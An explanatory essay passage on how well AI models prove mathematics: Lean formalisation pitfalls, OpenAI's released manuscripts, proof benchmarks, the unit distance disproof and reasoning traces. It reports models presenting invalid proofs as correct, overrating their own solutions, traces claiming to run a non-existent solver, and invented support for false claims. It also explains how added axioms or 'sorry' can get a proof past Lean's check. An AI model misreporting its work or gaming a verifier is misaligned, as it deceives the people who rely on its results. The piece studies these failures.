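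A newer model would probably translate more accurately. But the system treats almost any error message from Lean as a mistake by the student, so a bad translation can lead it to criticise a correct proof. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, though they report that it was not a big problem in their spot checks.

### A correct formal proof of a faulty solution

A stronger model may cause the opposite problem by repairing a mistake as it translates. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a short written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and called both factors nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0, and so is the claim about the factors, since x − 1 is negative when x < 1. The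 model's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

A grader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would have given full marks to a wrong solution. This matters especially for exams, where everyone already knows the statement is true and the marks depend on the written argument. For an open research problem, a formal proof of the right statement settles the main question, even if the written version contains mistakes.

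Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

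They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code can therefore support the theorem, but mathematicians still have to check the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. Their result covers all possible mathematical texts, so it rules out a perfect translator, but a program could still translate most exam solutions correctly.

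### The statement, the axioms and the placeholders

Lean checks a proof of the formal statement it is given, which may differ from the original problem. For example, Lean's basic whole numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. So it is easy to prove in Lean that a − b is never negative for these numbers, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who understands both the problem and Lean has to compare the two statements.

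A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, shows that this can be difficult even for a prominent result. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the pure form of the theory exists, which is part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the result establishes only a weak kind of existence, which doesn't count under the official problem description unless the proof also establishes further properties. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, says the published assessments of this material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Such a check can find translation errors, but it can't show that the claims answer the prize question.

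A solver can also get around the check by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If someone added the false "bounded area theorem" as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof that 1 = 0. Writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof has a similar effect, though Lean accepts the file with a warning. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no "sorry", and treats this as evidence that Lean had verified every step. A search for that word would miss an added axiom. Lean's command "#print axioms" is a better test because it lists the axioms a theorem depends on and reveals any use of "sorry".

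### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many proofs still have no formal version, partly because translating them takes so much work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. Its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. Models now do much of this work quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI needed 17 hours to formalise and verify its Navier–Stokes solution, after spending 88 hours finding it.

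On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

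OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, which is at best a minimum for the share with faults, because specialists had had little time to read the rest. Lean would reject an uncorrected sign error in a formal proof, but a model might correct the sign while translating the manuscript into Lean and leave the manuscript itself wrong.

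Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked.

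Independent checks have so far covered only parts of the collection. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Until it does, readers of manuscripts without formal proofs have to check the cited theorems, their hypotheses and the order of the argument by hand.

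## What the failures show about fluent text and valid reasoning

A correct final answer or clear, confident prose can mislead a reader who checks a model's proof by hand, because either can accompany an invalid proof. The reasoning trace can also mislead by giving a false picture of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have measured the gap between correct answers and valid proofs fairly well, the gap between good writing and valid argument less well, and the gap between traces and the model's actual computation hardly at all.

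### Correct answers with invalid proofs

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how a solver can have the answer without a proof. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the fraction is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even, so every odd k fails. Trying k = 4 with n = 2, 3 and 4 gives 6, 41 and 362. The natural guess is that every even k works. It is correct, but nearly all the difficulty lies in proving it.

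In *Proof or Bluff?*, experts graded full solutions to this problem and the other five. The current version covers eleven reasoning models, each of which attempted every problem four times. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less. Of the top four, only Gemini was available before the problems became public. At the time, leading models matched top human contestants in competitions that ask for numerical answers.

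The graders sorted the first serious error in each failed solution into four categories:

- **Logic:** a fallacy or an unjustified leap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, proved a claim for one index and then used it for all of them.
- **Assumption:** an unproved or false assumption on which later steps depend.
- **Creativity:** a strategy that was wrong from the start, such as arguing that the wrong player wins a game.
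- **Algebra or arithmetic:** a serious miscalculation.

Errors of logic were the most common. Most models calculated well, so the low scores mainly reflect weak arguments.

A model's score on final answers is a poor guide to its score on proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, human judges graded the proofs that came with correct final answers to competition problems from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right answer about equally often. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

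Scores on proofs have since risen sharply. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, reported that models scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports MathArena's results for the 2026 US olympiad, where GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. Three models graded these proofs, whereas people had graded the 2025 ones. Lenient grading can't explain a rise from near zero to 95%, but it could greatly inflate scores in the middle of the range. In *QEDBench*, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of flawed proofs and failed 9% of sound ones. A judge with those error rates would pass 47% of the proofs from a model whose proofs were valid only 17% of the time.

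*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) introduced ProofRank, a set of 382 competition problems with known answers. A solution counts only if it has the right answer and a complete justification. GPT-5.6 Sol met both conditions on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%. A model checked the justifications, and its judgments were correct for 93.5% of a sample of 200.

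Results are weaker on research problems, where specialists graded the proofs. Scientific American (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four to five of the ten problems right in the second batch of First Proof. For the best models, the gap between correct answers and valid proofs is probably now small on competition problems, but these results give no reason to assume the same for research.

### Well-written proofs that are wrong

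Clear writing did not indicate a valid proof in the 2025 olympiad test. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that o3-mini and o1-pro generally presented their solutions clearly and logically but averaged only 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them an average of 19.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, although it sometimes put a whole proof inside the box meant for a final answer or mixed its reasoning trace into the written solution.

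In ProofRank, a larger test, Petrov and colleagues compared solutions in pairs by how concise they were, how little calculation they needed and how easy they were to follow. They also rated how varied each model's approaches were. They normally left out wrong solutions. Including them shifted the ratings in favour of the weaker models. The five most accurate models lost ground on 18 of 20 ratings, and the other eight gained on 26 of 32. Step-3.5-Flash gained a great deal because its wrong solutions often gave simple, high-level arguments.

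The hardest step is often what makes a proof long and difficult to follow, so a solution that leaves it out will often read better. A strong instruction to be concise also led the models to skip difficult steps or assert them without proof, and their accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points.

### What a fluent proof costs its reader

Even a proof that is probably correct can be hard to use. *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist, describes an open problem that the author had been giving to colleagues since at least 2015. One of them, Ryan O'Donnell, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that there is probably no fast way to solve every case. The model produced a proof on its first try, after nearly an hour.

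The proof was more than seven pages long. The author found it well written on the surface, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. The author had trouble keeping the whole argument in mind, even though the problem was in their own field. The two researchers asked the model to look for faults and check many examples, and it found no faults.

The author suspected the proof was correct but decided it would be easier to find another than to understand it. The new proof took two pages and established a slightly stronger result. The model's work helped by showing which way the problem would turn out, but the author still spent considerable time on the problem and fell behind on other work.

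A proof should show that a statement is true and help the reader understand why. Here the model's proof gave an expert some confidence in the result but little understanding of it. The sentences were fluent, but the structure of the argument made the proof hard to follow. Length can also make a proof harder to follow. In ProofRank, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be.

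### The argument that models mainly retrieve

One explanation for invalid text that reads like reasoning is that models assemble it from results they have seen. *QEDBench* concludes from three premises that models "operate primarily as retrieval engines".

1. Models do well in fields where proofs follow a recipe and badly where they have to construct something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics.
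2. When a construction becomes difficult, models substitute an advanced theorem or an extra assumption.
3. Their scores fall when the rubric penalises advanced theorems.

Scores differ between fields, but the differences vary a lot by model. In graph theory, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 89.5% of the problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 15.8%. Gemini's score would be surprising if language models could only retrieve, because graph theory depends on construction.

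The evidence for substitution is mixed. Two models used the prime number theorem although the question seemed to rule it out, which is a good example of substitution. But *QEDBench* also cites a proof that assumed a graph was finite and solutions that never used connectedness. In these cases the models misread or ignored a condition, which has little to do with retrieving a theorem.

Scores fell slightly under the course rubric. Gemini 3.0 Pro's average went from 0.957 to 0.926, and these scores came from judge models that *QEDBench* describes as insensitive to the rubric.

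*QEDBench* also includes a test that counts against its conclusion that the models are retrieval engines. The researchers found solutions online for 88 of the problems and none for another 126. If models mostly retrieved solutions, they should do better on the first group, but they passed 70.4% of the problems with online solutions and 69.3% of those without. The samples are too small to rule out an advantage of a few points, and the researchers had reworded every problem, which makes an exact match harder to find. Still, *QEDBench* takes the result as evidence of "genuine mathematical deduction", which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion.

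The two conclusions are compatible if retrieval means recalling theorems and methods rather than whole solutions. But mathematicians do this too, so the claim about retrieval then needs evidence that models can't combine what they recall.

### Other explanations for the same failures

Three other explanations could account for much of the same evidence. They can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

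| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models mainly retrieve | They fail when no source combines the necessary ideas, however long they search |
| The instructions did not state the limits | They stop using forbidden theorems when the prompt names the limits |
| Training rewarded answers, not proofs | They find more right answers than valid proofs, and the gap narrows when developers reward proofs |
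| Models search too little | They produce more valid proofs when they can make several attempts and choose among them |

A plausible reason models use theorems from outside the course is that they weren't told its limits. *QEDBench* gave those limits to the judges, but its description of how the models wrote their solutions mentions only limits on length and time. *ProofRank* tested whether models can follow a restriction by asking them to use particular techniques from human solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and the most accurate models generally did best on this test too. But using a requested technique is easier to check than avoiding a whole class of theorems, and the published ratings only compare models with each other.

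Asking for proofs that were easier to follow raised the models' ratings by a median of only 66 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons against a model with the original rating. Clearer instructions may therefore reduce the use of advanced theorems without ending it. They also wouldn't prevent the circular proof about Q(√5), which would be wrong in any course.

The olympiad problem about k gives more direct evidence that training on answers matters. The model QwQ worked out that every even number satisfies the condition but gave 2 as its final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* attributes this to training that requires one boxed answer.

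The 2025 blog post *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* gives another example from the same olympiad. A polynomial of degree n has real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and for some k < n, every divisor of degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that the polynomial has a nonreal root. A solver can begin by assuming that n = k + 1, because if all the roots were real, any k + 1 of them would be the roots of a polynomial that meets the same conditions, and a contradiction for that polynomial is enough.

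In the post's dozens of samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither model took this step. Both still missed it when asked for as many observations about the problem as possible. But when given a description of the step and asked whether it made sense, o4-mini explained it correctly.

Reductions like this are routine in algebra courses, so a system good at retrieval should have found this one, though the step may be harder to find than it looks. Short-answer problems rarely need such a step, which may be why training on them didn't teach it. The rise in proof scores from 2025 to 2026 would also fit this explanation if developers began to reward proofs, but these results don't show what changed in training.

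The clearest evidence is on search. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems, and 26% of single attempts were valid. When the model chose the best of its eight proofs by comparing them in pairs, 47% of its choices were valid. In many cases it could produce a valid proof but didn't do so reliably. More attempts help less when they all follow the same plan, and *Proof or Bluff?* found that models often repeated one wrong strategy across all four attempts.

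Limited search and training on answers together explain more of these results than retrieval does. But most of the results concern problems that people had already solved. An unsolved problem is a better test of retrieval, because no source contains its solution.

### The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. His best arrangement was a scaled square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, the distance 5 occurs in 12 directions, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into 1, so a point far from the edge is exactly 1 away from 12 others.

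Distances that occur in more directions give more pairs. With the best choices, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1 + c/log log n), for some positive constant c. This exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts believed him.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements of points that disprove the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

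1. Choose a number system in which a list of f complex numbers, its coordinates, represents each element. The system must have many special elements whose coordinates all have absolute value 1.
2. Collect the elements with a certain fixed denominator whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R. Adding a special element to one whose coordinates are at most R − 1 gives another element of the collection. The two are exactly 1 apart in every coordinate.
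3. Keep just one coordinate of each element. A complex number is a point in the plane, so this gives a set of points with many pairs at distance 1.
4. Let f grow. Suppose there are at least aᶠ pairs among at most bᶠ points, with a greater than b. The exponent is then at least log a/log b, however large f becomes. With a = 12 and b = 10, for example, it would be about 1.08.

Erdős's grid is the case f = 1. The new idea was to let f grow while keeping a and b fixed. This requires an infinite family of suitable number systems, which algebraists already knew how to build.

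The explicit exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount above 1 is enough to disprove the conjecture. *A Discovery by Accident?*, an opinion piece about the result, reports that Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, later raised the exponent to about 1.014.

This proof is strong evidence against the claim that models mainly retrieve. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, describes the original version as "completely valid". The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The Washington Post cites OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that it was a general model with no special tuning for mathematics and no human input. The mathematician Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without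 hesitation.

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature, so the model relied on recall, but no source combined them in this way. A model that followed the prevailing view would have tried to prove the conjecture, as most people did.

### Insight, search or luck

Bloom says people had missed the construction because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number systems and know the relevant algebra. A model that has broad knowledge and can keep trying for a long time is more likely than a person to meet all four conditions.

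Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Search can replace a short hint, because 10 yes-or-no choices allow only 1,024 combinations. With 40 choices, there are about a trillion. He thinks a few short hints would have been enough here, such as looking for a counterexample and trying number systems of increasing size. He calls this speculation, and expects models to solve problems that are harder to explain away.

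Another system's attempt also suggests that search matters. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that ran many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds. According to the paper, the program independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The paper reports no independent check of the resulting 22-page draft like the one the original proof received. The people who ran the program also knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set the task.

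*A Discovery by Accident?* argues that the disproof came from the same process that produces hallucinations and happened to be true. In this view, the model can't distinguish its discoveries from its mistakes. The essay rightly points out that the number of failed attempts is unknown. One success in ten attempts would be much more impressive than one in ten thousand.

But luck is a better explanation for finding an idea than for carrying it out. If a proof has 100 steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole proof will be right about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will be right more than a third of the time. A long valid proof therefore suggests that the model was reliable at each step, unless OpenAI discarded a huge number of failures.

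Models also have some ability to recognise valid proofs. When o4-mini chose among its own proofs, its success rate rose above the 26% expected if it couldn't tell valid proofs from invalid ones. This ability is limited, however. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of those by other models.

### What FrontierMath adds

The unit distance result is a single proof, so it can't show how often a model succeeds. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test, can. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. When the original set appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

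Astra's FrontierMath score is also difficult to explain by retrieval, because the problems are private and very hard. But FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a model could reach the right answer with an unproved step, as o3 often did on easier problems, and still get full credit. The score is strong evidence that Astra can solve hard problems, but it doesn't show what share of its proofs would satisfy an expert. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain many more proofs, but independent checks have covered only part of the collection.

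*QEDBench* tested five models from 2025 and described them as retrieval engines. That description was doubtful even then, and the unit distance disproof makes it hard to defend as a general account of newer models. But the disproof doesn't show that their ordinary proofs are reliable, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still failed about half of First Proof's problems.

### Reasoning traces and what the model computed

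A reasoning trace doesn't settle whether a model recalled a result or worked it out, because the trace is itself generated text and may not match the computation behind the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' study of logic puzzles, some responses described running a solver that the model didn't have. When Lu and colleagues inserted corrections into faulty traces, the model accepted most of them but usually still reached the wrong outcome.

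The published lines from the unit distance trace include what looks like a turning point, "Number fields deserve a closer look," which a reader can recognise as a sensible idea. But the trace doesn't explain other choices. For example, the model used a slightly more awkward family of number systems than it needed. Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear, though they found one line that mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler family.

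Gowers saw no obvious sign in the trace that the model searches less efficiently than people do. He added that a lot of "actual thought" could lie behind each step the model presents. Testing this possibility would require looking inside the model as well as reading its text.

A grader can ignore this gap, because a written solution is valid or invalid whatever produced it. A model may write a valid proof after a confused trace, or rely on a false lemma after a sensible trace. But the gap matters to anyone who uses a trace as evidence of how a model reasons.

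### Where the likeness to students ends

Students also misapply theorems, skip the difficult step and justify a statement by repeating it. The lecturers in Karlsruhe recognised several of these errors from their own students' exams. Mathematicians have a joking name, "proof by intimidation", for an argument that relies on jargon and the word "trivial". So these errors alone can't show that a writer is unable to reason.

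According to *Proof or Bluff?*, human contestants can usually tell whether they have solved a problem, and their most common failure is not finding a solution. The models, by contrast, almost always presented their answers as correct. The main exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission of failure, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

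This difference may be shrinking. *Even more on AI and math* follows an earlier post, *More on AI and math*, which reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on two problems but at least didn't pretend to have succeeded. O'Donnell's successful attempt came later, on one of the same problems. Two problems are too few to establish a trend.

Models also have different strengths from people. They produced nine correct solutions to the geometry problem in the 2025 olympiad, all using long calculations without any geometric insight. In ProofRank, 24% of the models' correct solutions used an approach that didn't appear in the collected human solutions. In number theory, the models often used obscure techniques from the literature.

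A lecturer can therefore infer less from a model's written answer than from a student's. A student who uses an advanced theorem correctly has probably studied the subject, and one who writes a clear page of argument probably understands most of it. Neither inference is safe for a model, which can write in the style of an advanced textbook whether or not it has a proof. The lecturer can ask a student to explain a doubtful step in person. A model will explain it too, but it may invent further support for a false claim, as happened in some of the traces that Lu and colleagues examined.
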